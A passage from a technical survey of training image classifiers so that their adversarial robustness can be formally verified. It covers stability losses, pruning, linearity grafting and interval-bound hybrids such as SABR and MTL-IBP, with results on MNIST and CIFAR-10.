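| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

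The count in the first row may be too low because the verifier left 300 of that network's images undecided. The rows at larger radii are for networks that had certified training, but Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks show the same trend.

An attack that misses many adversarial examples also makes training less effective. The step function in a binarised network has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD needs a substitute for it. With a common substitute, Jia and Rinard's large CIFAR-10 network had 22.79% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but exact verification showed that its true robust accuracy was 11.13%. Jia and Rinard then chose a smoother substitute and adjusted it before each epoch to make the attack succeed as often as possible. True robust accuracy rose to 20.08%, although accuracy under PGD rose only to 24.69%. In the last ten epochs, they also trained on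 the verifier's counterexamples for images on which PGD had failed, which raised true robust accuracy to 22.55%.

PGD can rank two networks in the wrong order. At a test radius of 0.1, Jia and Rinard's small MNIST network trained at radius 0.1 had 93.47% accuracy under PGD, and the one trained at 0.3 had 91.74%. Their true robust accuracies were 89.29% and 90.24%, respectively.

### Critical radii

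Verifying at a single radius gives little information about how robust each image is. The critical radius of an image is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The network is robust at every smaller radius and not at any larger one. An exact verifier can find the critical radius by minimising this distance directly or by binary search over radii. If the search times out, it gives only a range for the critical radius. For example, if the verifier proves an image robust at 0.08, finds an adversarial example at 0.12 and runs out of time at 0.10, the critical radius lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

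Jia and Rinard's verifier settled almost every image at three radii, so their verified accuracies can be turned into a rough distribution of critical radii. For the small MNIST network, the percentages of test images are:

| Critical radius | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 2.56 | 5.69 |
| Up to 0.1 | 8.15 | 4.07 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 22.80 | 8.10 |
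| 0.2 to 0.3 | 41.04 | 15.72 |
| Above 0.3 | 25.45 | 66.42 |

Training at the larger radius increased the critical radius of most images, but it also more than doubled the number of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. An average critical radius would not show this. Carlini and colleagues' fourfold increase after adversarial training, for example, is an average over 35 cases that the verifier finished.

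The distribution also affects verification time. An image whose critical radius is far below the verification radius usually has many adversarial examples, so a search soon finds one. If the critical radius is far above the verification radius, the margin tends to stay well above zero, and loose bounds may be enough for a proof. Most of the slow images are in between. When Jia and Rinard verified the network trained at 0.1, the average solving time was 34 times as long at a radius of 0.3 as at 0.2, and 41% of the images had a critical radius between those two values. The distribution may account for part of the speed-up they found with a larger training radius.

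Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit PGD's low success rate near the edge of the ball to train a network that only looks robust, by placing as many of the nearest adversarial examples as possible just inside the ball.

Ordinary adversarial training may drift in this direction by itself, because an adversarial example that the attack misses adds nothing to the training loss. A quick check is to run PGD at radii slightly above the training radius. If accuracy drops sharply there, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, many critical radii probably lie close to the training radius. Some may be below it, and counting those requires a verifier.

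## Adding sparsity and stability to adversarial training

After plain adversarial training, Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST network had about 1,500 ReLUs that the verifier couldn't prove stable, and the verifier timed out on 77 of 100 images. To reduce the number of non-zero weights and unstable ReLUs, they kept the attack but added two penalties to the training loss, and simplified the network after training.

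### The procedure and its settings

1. Train against PGD and add an $\ell_1$ penalty. Its constant $\lambda$ was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ on MNIST and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10, the highest values that didn't lower accuracy on unperturbed images.
2. After training, set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.
3. Run the training images through the network and count how often each ReLU is on. Replace it with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of them, and with a linear unit if it is off for fewer than 10%.
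4. For the final version, add a loss that rewards stable ReLUs to the training in step 1, then simplify the network as before.

Xiao and colleagues trained for 70 epochs on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10. They raised the attack's radius steadily from 0.01 to $\varepsilon$ over the first half of training, which helped training converge.

If a ReLU is on for every training image, replacing it with a linear unit doesn't change the network's output on those images. The 10% limit also allows replacements that change the output slightly. The verifier checks the simplified network, so that is the network to deploy.

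On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the additions had these effects:

| Version | Unperturbed accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out | ReLUs not proved stable | Time for bounds | Time for search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with $\ell_1$ penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 79.13 s | 21.99 s |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 19.30 s | 11.71 s |
| + ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 9.61 s | 6.43 s |
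| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 4.98 s | 0.49 s |

The table omits the network with plain adversarial training because its 19% verified accuracy came from only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour each. The rows in the table cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds each, so the mean times aren't comparable. The difference in time limits doesn't explain the rise in verified accuracy, because the plain network had 30 times as long per image.

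Removing small weights nearly halved the search time but left the number of unsettled ReLUs almost unchanged, so the verifier was faster mainly because its linear programs were smaller. The $\ell_1$ penalty had left many weights close to zero, and the solver had to process them until step 2 removed them.

The stability loss cut the number of undecided images from 287 to 5 but did not make the network measurably more robust. The share of images that the verifier did not refute went from 94.45% to 94.38%, so almost all of the gain in verified accuracy came from proofs that now finished in time.

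*Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) also found that removing whole units helps more than removing single weights. It tested several verifiers on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The verifiers mostly failed to finish within ten minutes on unpruned networks with 896 units. Removing units helped every verifier, while removing weights helped only on small networks and when a very large share, such as 90%, was removed.

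Zero weights probably matter less for current GPU verifiers, because a GPU usually multiplies whole matrices, including the zeros, while a mixed-integer solver can skip them. GPU verifiers would still benefit from the tighter bounds. In interval arithmetic, the width of a unit's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so smaller weights narrow the ranges in every later layer.

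### The ReLU stability loss

A ReLU is provably stable if the lower and upper bounds on its pre-activation, $l$ and $u$, have the same sign. A penalty could use the product of the two signs directly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training couldn't follow it. Xiao and colleagues use the product of the bounds themselves, which is positive for a stable unit and negative for an unstable one:

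$$R(l, u) = -\tanh(1 + ul)$$

Training sums this loss over all the ReLUs with equal weight. The tanh keeps each unit's loss between −1 and 1, so a few units with very wide bounds can't dominate the total.

In the two-unit network from the hand-worked proof, unit $a$ has bounds of −0.2 and 0.2. Their product is −0.04, and the loss is $-\tanh(0.96) = -0.744$. If the unit's bias rises by 0.3, the bounds become 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always on. The product becomes 0.05, and the loss falls to $-\tanh(1.05) = -0.782$.

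The bias change also lowers the margin, so the constant in the margin has to rise from 0.25 to 0.55 to compensate. The margin is then $0.25 - a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, where $a$ is the original pre-activation, and its minimum is still 0.05. The verifier only has to split on $b$, which leaves two cases instead of three.

Gradient descent wouldn't necessarily find this change. A small rise in the bias moves both bounds up equally, which changes their product in proportion to $u + l$. For bounds of −0.2 and 0.2 that sum is zero, so the stability loss has zero gradient with respect to the bias. Narrowing the range does lower the loss. With bounds of −0.01 and 0.01 the loss is −0.762, about halfway to the value for the stable unit, even though the ReLU still switches.

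The loss can also be a poor measure of how close a unit is to stability. With bounds of −0.1 and 5, a shift of 0.1 would make the unit stable, but its loss is −0.462, much worse than the −0.744 of a unit that needs a shift of 0.2. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) replaces this loss with the distance to stability, which is the smaller of $-l$ and $u$ for an unstable unit and zero for a stable one. It adds a second penalty on the average width of the bounds and a third on the error of the linear relaxation. With all three, solving was up to 10,000 times faster than with no penalty. However, Tsay's networks are regression models inside larger optimisation problems, and nobody seems to have tried the penalties on adversarially trained classifiers.

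### Naive and improved interval arithmetic

The stability loss needs bounds for every ReLU and every training image at each update. Computing these with linear programs would be far too slow, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications and lets the gradient pass through. The naive version of this method is the layer-by-layer calculation described earlier.

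The improved version keeps track of units that are always on. In Xiao and colleagues' example, an input $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$, and the next unit adds them. Naive arithmetic gives the hidden units ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so it puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both hidden units are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the sum is always 4. The improved version combines the two layers' weights before computing the bounds, so the $x$ terms cancel.

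Neither naive nor improved arithmetic misses an unstable ReLU, but both label some stable ones as unstable, and training then penalises those units for no benefit. In the third layer of the MNIST network trained with the stability loss at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the verifier found an average of 14.7 unstable ReLUs, compared with 19.0 for improved arithmetic and 33.5 for naive arithmetic. In the first two layers, both methods' counts were within 2% of the verifier's.

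The tighter bounds make little difference at a small radius but help at a larger one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, verified accuracy was 94.33% with improved arithmetic and 94.32% with naive arithmetic. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it was 80.68% with improved arithmetic and 76.70% with naive arithmetic. At this radius, the network trained with naive arithmetic had lower verified accuracy than the one trained without stability loss (77.99%) and more unstable ReLUs (179 instead of 161).

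Improved arithmetic takes more time and memory because it multiplies whole weight matrices together. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues had to train on batches of 16 images instead of 128. To save time, they used the stability loss only in the last fifth of training.

### The cost in accuracy

The table compares networks with and without the stability loss. All use the $\ell_1$ penalty and both kinds of pruning. The upper bound on robust accuracy is the accuracy under PGD or the share of images the verifier didn't refute, whichever is lower. Accuracies are in percent.

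| Dataset and radius | Unperturbed | Verified | Upper bound | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 94.45 → 94.38 | 6.43 → 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 90.71 → 89.98 | 9.41 → 1.13 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 83.83 → 81.70 | 11.80 → 2.78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 50.23 → 47.79 | 21.75 → 13.50 s |
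| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 31.28 → 22.74 | 82.91 → 22.33 s |

On MNIST, the stability loss is worthwhile because it makes searches 4 to 13 times faster and lowers accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 3.5 points and raises verified accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The result at 8/255 is harder to judge. Verified accuracy nearly triples, but accuracy on unperturbed images falls by ten points. The true robust accuracy is between 7.09% and 31.28% without the stability loss and between 20.27% and 22.74% with it, so the network that is easier to verify may well be the less robust of the two.

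### Choosing the weight

Too much weight on stability makes a network too simple. In the extreme case, every ReLU keeps the same state for all images, so the network is a linear classifier, which is trivial to verify but not very accurate. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Xiao and colleagues found that raising the weight on the stability loss from zero to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by one percentage point.

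They chose $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for that radius after trying a range of values. The weights for CIFAR-10 were about ten times higher, $1 \times 10^{-3}$ at 2/255 and $2 \times 10^{-3}$ at 8/255, so a weight chosen for one dataset is only a starting point for tuning on another.

One practical way to choose the weight is to train several networks with increasing values, then attack and verify each on a few hundred held-out images. If verification times out on many images, a higher weight may make some of them provable. Once the verified accuracy is close to the upper bound, raising the weight further can gain almost nothing and will probably lower both. The MNIST network at 0.1 had reached this point, with a gap of 0.05 points.

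### Why the larger network failed at 0.3

Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger MNIST network, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it did better than the small network. The verifier reached a definite answer on all of the first 1,000 test images and proved 95.60% robust. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, verified accuracy was only 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small network.

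The larger network wasn't obviously less robust than the small one. Its accuracy under PGD was 93.25%, about a point higher. The verifier refuted robustness for 16.3% of the images, including those the network misclassified even without an attack, and timed out on another 24.1%. Timeouts therefore accounted for most of the images it didn't prove robust.

Memory limits had forced Xiao and colleagues to use naive interval arithmetic for the larger network. Its errors accumulate over more layers than in the small network, and they matter more at a large radius, where the naive bounds had also caused problems for the small network. The larger network had 251 unsettled ReLUs, compared with 102 in the small one. The relaxation's errors also pass through more layers before reaching the scores, so each unsettled ReLU may have a larger effect. One network at each setting isn't enough to separate these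 causes.

Larger networks also take longer to bound, and the search times exclude this step. The verifier needed 157 to 171 seconds per image to compute bounds for the larger MNIST networks and about 340 to 400 seconds for the CIFAR-10 ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, the search that followed took an average of 0.27 seconds.

### Neuron behaviour consistency

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, encourage stable units without computing bounds. A ReLU behaves consistently between two images if it is on for both or off for both. For each training image, an attack looks for the allowed change that makes the activations least consistent, and training then makes them more consistent at that point. The loss is

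$$L(f(x), y) - \beta \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \Big[ \sum_i \frac{\cos(\hat z_i(x), \hat z_i(x'))}{\gamma_i} - \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) \Big]$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy on the original image and the sum runs over the hidden layers. The search is PGD with a random start and 10 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from TRADES, and without the cosine terms the formula would be the TRADES loss.

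The number of units that switch has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between a layer's pre-activations at the two images. The divisor $\gamma_i$ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest, and so on. Larger layers therefore get less weight, which leaves them freer to extract complex features.

The cosine is only a rough measure of switching. If two units go from (3, 0.1) to (3, −0.1), the second one switches, but the cosine is 0.998. If they go from (1, 1) to (3, 0.5), neither switches, yet the cosine is 0.81. The loss therefore mostly discourages large changes in a layer's overall pattern and adds little penalty when a unit barely crosses zero.

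The attack also returns only a single point of the ball, so the method does not penalise a ReLU that switches only at some other point. Interval arithmetic would have flagged that ReLU, but the method avoids the loose bounds that hamper the stability loss in deep networks.

### Results across radii

Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3 with four methods and verified them at three radii. They used α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The small network has the same layer sizes as Xiao and colleagues', and the large one has about two million parameters. The percentages are:

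| Training | Unperturbed accuracy, small | Verified at 0.1, small | Verified at 0.2, small | Verified at 0.3, small | Verified at 0.2, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.2 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 35.5 | 0.2 |
| TRADES | 99.0 | 96.6 | 89.5 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| ReLU stability loss | 98.9 | 96.4 | 79.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Behaviour consistency | 98.8 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 60.1 | 46.3 |

At radius 0.1 all four methods do well, including plain PGD training. Its 95.0% is far above the 19% that Xiao and colleagues got with their verifier. The larger training radius and the faster verifier both help, but the two experiments don't show how much each contributes. At the larger radii, behaviour consistency clearly does best, though none of the four methods gave any proofs on the large network at 0.3.

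The row for the stability loss does not seem to be a fair test. Xiao and colleagues verified 80.68% at 0.3 with the same layer sizes, the same time limit and an older verifier. Only about 2% of their network's ReLUs were unsettled, compared with 97.6% in Liu and colleagues' version. Liu and colleagues write that they used the original settings, but their network may have lacked the $\ell_1$ penalty and the pruning. On this evidence, Xiao and colleagues' full procedure still does better than behaviour consistency at 0.3.

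In Liu and colleagues' experiments, combining the two losses worked much better than using the stability loss alone. They trained for 200 epochs with the stability loss and then 200 more with both. Verified accuracy at 0.3 rose from 7.0% to 79.4% on the small network and from 0% to 38.9% on the large one. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 3.5 points on the small network and 0.5 on the large one.

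On CIFAR-10, the advantage of behaviour consistency depends on the verification radius. For the smallest network, trained at 8/255, verification at 2/255 gave fewer proofs with behaviour consistency than with PGD training (42.0% against 49.0%), but at 4/255 it gave more (31.0% against 17.0%). At 8/255, behaviour consistency reached 7.5%, and no other method exceeded 1%. It also had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images, 51.8%, compared with 62.8% for PGD training.

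To separate verifiability from accuracy, Liu and colleagues started from one standardly trained CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it with each method at 2/255 until the accuracies were similar. They verified 200 images at the same radius:

| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images verified | Stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6% | 10.0% | 1 | 5.3% |
| PGD | 69.6% | 54.3% | 79 | 50.8% |
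| TRADES | 69.8% | 55.8% | 77 | 53.0% |
| ReLU stability loss | 69.3% | 56.7% | 89 | 60.9% |
| Behaviour consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 92 | 77.6% |

In this comparison, the stability loss comes within three verified images of behaviour consistency. The gap was much wider on the largest network, which has 2.5 million parameters: 51 images verified against 5. Chance may have affected these results, because they come from single runs in which Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed at zero. The title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) suggests that networks that differ only in their seed can differ greatly in how robust a verifier can prove them to be.

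The first two rows compare standard and adversarial training directly, which earlier experiments did not do. PGD training raised the share of provably stable ReLUs from 5.3% to 50.8%, with the same architecture and verifier. In two larger networks, the share rose from 2.8% to 39.4% and from zero to 17.0%. Some of the increase may reflect tighter bounds on units that already never switched, but tighter bounds also help a verifier. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' own statement that adversarial training doesn't improve verifiability.

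The weight $\beta$ can also be too high. Liu and colleagues varied it on the smallest CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and verified 50 images for each value:

| $\beta$ | Unperturbed accuracy | Verified | Stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 22% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 34% | 60.9% |
| 6 | 67.1% | 32% | 71.8% |
| 9 | 66.0% | 32% | 74.3% |

Above 3, the network keeps getting more stable and less accurate, and the verifier proves no more images.

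### Editing a trained network

Weight removal and ReLU replacement both edit a network after training, and later methods extend this idea. *VNN* (2023) treats the editing as an optimisation problem, changing a trained network to make it easier to verify while keeping its predictions about as accurate. On MNIST and two medical datasets, verifiers proved the resulting networks robust much more often than the originals. Liu and colleagues point out that the method uses mixed-integer programming to make the network sparser, which may be too slow for large networks.

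*Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) prunes the smallest weights after training with both a robustness loss and a stability loss. A weight's size then reflects its importance for both goals, so pruning should do little harm to either. *Training for Verification* adjusts the biases of unstable units during training, much like the change to unit $a$ in the worked example.

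Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace selected ReLUs with linear functions whose slope and intercept are trainable. Xiao and colleagues' replacements are the special cases with no intercept and a slope of 0 or 1. A verifier never has to split a linear unit, whatever the image or radius. Chen and colleagues choose ReLUs that are often unstable but have little effect on the output, and they report complete verification of adversarially trained networks with 17 million parameters.

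All of these methods change the network that the verifier checks. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that this leaves the original network unverified, and instead proposes looking for units that become stable in parts of the search. The objection is serious if the original network is already in use, but someone who can deploy the edited network loses only whatever accuracy the edit removes.

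### Grafting with a current verifier

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, use a different rule to choose which ReLUs to replace with linear units. Among the ReLUs that are most often unstable, they choose those with the largest product of the width of their bounds and the size of an outgoing weight, because these add the most error to the next layer. They start from an adversarially trained network, make these replacements, and continue adversarial training.

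They also propose a slope loss based on the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, whose slope is $u/(u-l)$. The slope is 0.5 for a unit with bounds of −0.2 and 0.2, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the unit becomes stable. The loss pushes the slope away from 0.5. Unlike the product $ul$, the slope doesn't change when both bounds shrink by the same factor, so training can't lower this loss just by making the unit's values smaller.

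Han and Kim verified their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with α,β-CROWN, using the first 1,000 test images and a limit of 300 seconds. The results, in percent, were:

| Network and method | Unperturbed | PGD | Verified | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarial training only | 80.13 | 63.00 | 36.70 | 16.74 |
| Small, original grafting | 73.49 | 57.40 | 48.10 | 5.44 |
| Small, new choice of units | 73.16 | 57.17 | 51.60 | 5.08 |
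| 17 million parameters, adversarial training only | 89.56 | 74.06 | 0.20 | 17.32 |
| 17 million parameters, original grafting | 78.65 | 62.17 | 9.40 | 9.21 |
| 17 million parameters, new choice of units | 79.62 | 62.62 | 32.30 | 8.80 |
| 17 million parameters, new choice, slope loss, $\ell_1$ penalty and weight pruning | 68.86 | 55.80 | 51.40 | 1.21 |

With adversarial training alone, the large network was more accurate under attack than the small one, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. The last row shows that proofs are possible at that size. But the training that made them possible lowered the large network's accuracy on unperturbed images by 21 points, and its verified accuracy is no higher than the small network's.

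On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, the slope loss stabilized too many ReLUs. It left only 0.25% of them unstable in one network, but accuracy was 86.65% under PGD and verified accuracy was 81.80%. The original grafting method with Xiao and colleagues' stability loss left 5.05% unstable and reached 97.70% accuracy under PGD and 95.30% verified accuracy.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Han and Kim's small network reached 21.40% verified accuracy and 49.81% accuracy on unperturbed images. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues had reached a similar verified accuracy, 20.27%, but only 40.45% accuracy on unperturbed images. The newer result also benefits from a stronger verifier and a longer time limit.

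Han and Kim also compared grafting with methods that train directly on computed bounds. At 2/255 on the same small network, two recent ones reached verified accuracies of 57.0% and 58.3%, while grafting reached 51.60%. Grafting was more accurate on unperturbed images, at 73.16% compared with about 71% for the other two. It also trained in 39 minutes, while they each took about three hours.

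## Combining attacks with computed bounds in training

Stability penalties and grafting keep the training attack and make the network easier to verify. The methods that outperformed grafting in Han and Kim's comparison also include computed bounds on the scores in the training loss.

An attack and a bound approximate the same worst-case loss from opposite sides. For one training image,

$$L_{\text{adv}} \ \le \ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \ \le \ L_{\text{bound}}$$

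where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the attacked image and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is the loss computed from lower bounds on the margins. Someone who needs proofs can minimise either one or something in between. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, studied losses that move from one end to the other as a single weight changes.

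In the two-unit network from the hand-worked proof, the lowest margin is 0.05, which gives a two-class cross-entropy of 0.67. PGD finds this margin from most starting points, but when it starts in the flat corner of the square it returns a margin of 0.25 and a loss of 0.58. Interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least −0.15, which gives an upper bound of 0.77 on the loss.

### The interval-bound loss

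Interval-bound training, or IBP training (for "interval bound propagation"), runs interval arithmetic through the network for every training image. This gives a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ on the correct class's lead over each wrong class $j$. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

This is the usual cross-entropy, computed as if every lead took its lowest possible value at once. If it falls below $\ln 2$, all the $\underline{m}_j$ are positive, and the interval bounds alone prove the image robust.

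The loss falls when the margins grow and also when the bounds become tighter. The earlier network with cancelling weights shows the second effect. Write its large weight as $w$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

While both units stay on, the margin is $2x_2$, and its minimum at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 0.8 for any $w$. The interval bound on that minimum is $0.8 - 0.2w$. At $w = 5$ the bound is −0.2, which is too low to prove robustness, but at $w = 2$ it is 0.4, which is enough. Because $w$ doesn't affect the true minimum, adversarial training doesn't push it down, whereas interval-bound training does, even if the large weight would help the network classify other images.

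In a deep network this pressure acts on every layer, because the error of interval arithmetic grows exponentially with depth. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measures the pressure by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds. For the small network above, it is 0.17 at $w = 5$ and 0.33 at $w = 2$. A value near 1 means that interval bounds are almost exact, which requires severe restrictions on the weights. At small radii, the networks with the highest verified accuracy had values near zero. At large radii, all the networks had much higher values, and the network with the lowest value was no longer the best.

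The restrictions greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues' interval-bound network classifies 67.49% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 88.67% for the same architecture after PGD training and 91.27% after standard training.

Tighter bounds often make training worse. Linear relaxations approximate the network more closely than intervals do, but the resulting loss is less smooth and can jump as the weights change, so gradient descent has more trouble reducing it. Compared with interval-bound training, CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final scores, had verified accuracy about one percentage point higher at 2/255 and almost three points lower at 8/255.

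Interval-bound training also has to start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually to the target, which took 80 of 160 epochs in Mao and colleagues' runs at 2/255. A special initialisation keeps the bounds from exploding in the first layers.

### Attacking an intermediate layer

COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev published in 2020, applies the attack to an intermediate layer of the network. It first computes a set that contains every value the layer can take for inputs in the ball. PGD then searches this set for the point that raises the loss most, and COLT trains the later layers on the point PGD finds.

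Suppose the method computes an interval box for the hidden outputs of the two-unit network. Each output ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the attack searches a square and finds the corner (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.15. No allowed input produces this corner, so the later layers train against a harder case than any real attack. This training makes a proof that uses the same box easier. COLT itself used a tighter relaxation than a box.

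TAPS, a later method, returns to interval bounds for the first part of the network and runs PGD through the rest. The intervals make the set of intermediate values too large, while PGD may miss the worst point in it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, which takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with TAPS took about 31 hours, compared with 3 hours for interval-bound training.

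De Palma and colleagues write that COLT and similar additions to adversarial training did well at small radii but fell behind elsewhere. Later methods still combined attacks with bounds, but in a simpler way.

### A small box around an attacked image

SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in 2023, keeps the interval loss but computes it over a much smaller region:

1. Run PGD to find an attacked image.
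2. Choose a fraction $\lambda$ and move the attacked image inwards, if necessary, until a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around it fits inside the original ball.
3. Compute the interval-bound loss over the small box only.

SABR reduces to adversarial training when $\lambda = 0$, because the box is a single point, and to interval-bound training when $\lambda = 1$, because the box fills the ball.

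In the two-unit network, PGD can end at (0.6, 0.6). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the small box runs from 0.58 to 0.60 in both coordinates. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.03 on the margin in this box, close to the true minimum of 0.05 and far above the bound of −0.15 for the whole square.

The small box can also exclude the worst-case input. If PGD stays at (0.45, 0.48), both units are off throughout the box around that point, and the bound is 0.25. The SABR loss is then below the true worst-case loss, so it isn't a valid upper bound, and a low value doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

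The best fraction $\lambda$ depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. At 2/255 they also shrank the range of each ReLU's output by a fifth, which loosens the restriction and moves the loss further from a valid bound.

### Weighted mixtures of attack and bound

De Palma and colleagues proposed three simpler hybrids. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, averages the two losses:

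$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

CC-IBP, short for "convex combination", averages the leads over the wrong classes and then computes a single cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\, m_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{m}_j]}\Big)$$

Here $m_j(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the lead over class $j$ at the attacked image. Both formulas give adversarial training at $\alpha = 0$ and interval-bound training at $\alpha = 1$. Exp-IBP, the third hybrid, averages the logarithms of the two losses and has the same endpoints.

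The weights that work best at small radii are very small, such as the $\alpha = 0.01$ that Mao and colleagues used at 2/255, but they still matter because interval bounds can be extremely loose. If a two-class example has a margin of 2 under attack and an interval bound of −20, the adversarial loss is 0.13 and the interval loss is 20. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the interval term then contributes 0.20 to the MTL-IBP loss, more than the adversarial term does.

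The CC-IBP loss for the same example is 0.16, compared with 0.33 for MTL-IBP, and the CC-IBP gradient with respect to the interval bound is about seven times smaller. When the network already resists the attack comfortably, CC-IBP trains it less strongly to improve the interval bound, whereas MTL-IBP continues to train for this until the bound itself is good. The same $\alpha$ therefore has different effects in the two methods. De Palma and colleagues proved that for cross-entropy the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss.

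As $\alpha$ falls from 1, accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under attack both rise. Verified accuracy also rises at first, because the network is less restricted and the verifier can still prove that it is robust. Below some value of $\alpha$, verified accuracy drops sharply, although the other two keep rising. The best $\alpha$ is just above this value, and is larger for a weaker verifier.

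At a perturbation radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.5. The relaxation errors are larger at this radius, and a network trained mostly against an attack has too many unstable units for any current search to handle.

The attack in these mixtures can be weak. De Palma and colleagues mostly used one step of FGSM with a random start. Mao and colleagues found that more steps lowered MTL-IBP's verified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they used eight steps and doubled the attack's radius.

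### Why an invalid bound can lead to more proofs

The training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound, because the verifier supplies the proof after training. Training only has to produce a robust network that the verifier can handle. Using a loss that is valid under interval arithmetic restricts training to networks that even the crudest verifier can handle, and much of that restriction is unnecessary with an exact verifier.

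Mao and colleagues ran verifiers of increasing strength on their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The first three columns give verified accuracy in percent, and the last gives the share of images that no attack refuted:

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
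| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, but branch and bound proves more images robust for it than for the others. For the interval-bound network, branch and bound raises the share of images proved robust by less than two points, and a perfect verifier could add at most 0.11 more. The other unproven images are misclassified or have adversarial examples.

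The MTL-IBP network is more robust, not just easier to verify, because its true robust accuracy is at least 64.41% and the interval-bound network's is at most 56.10%.

De Palma and colleagues compared their losses with a closer estimate of the worst-case loss and found that a better approximation didn't necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and verified robustness. Training seems to need an extra incentive for tight bounds, which an exact worst-case loss would not provide.

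### The methods on the same network

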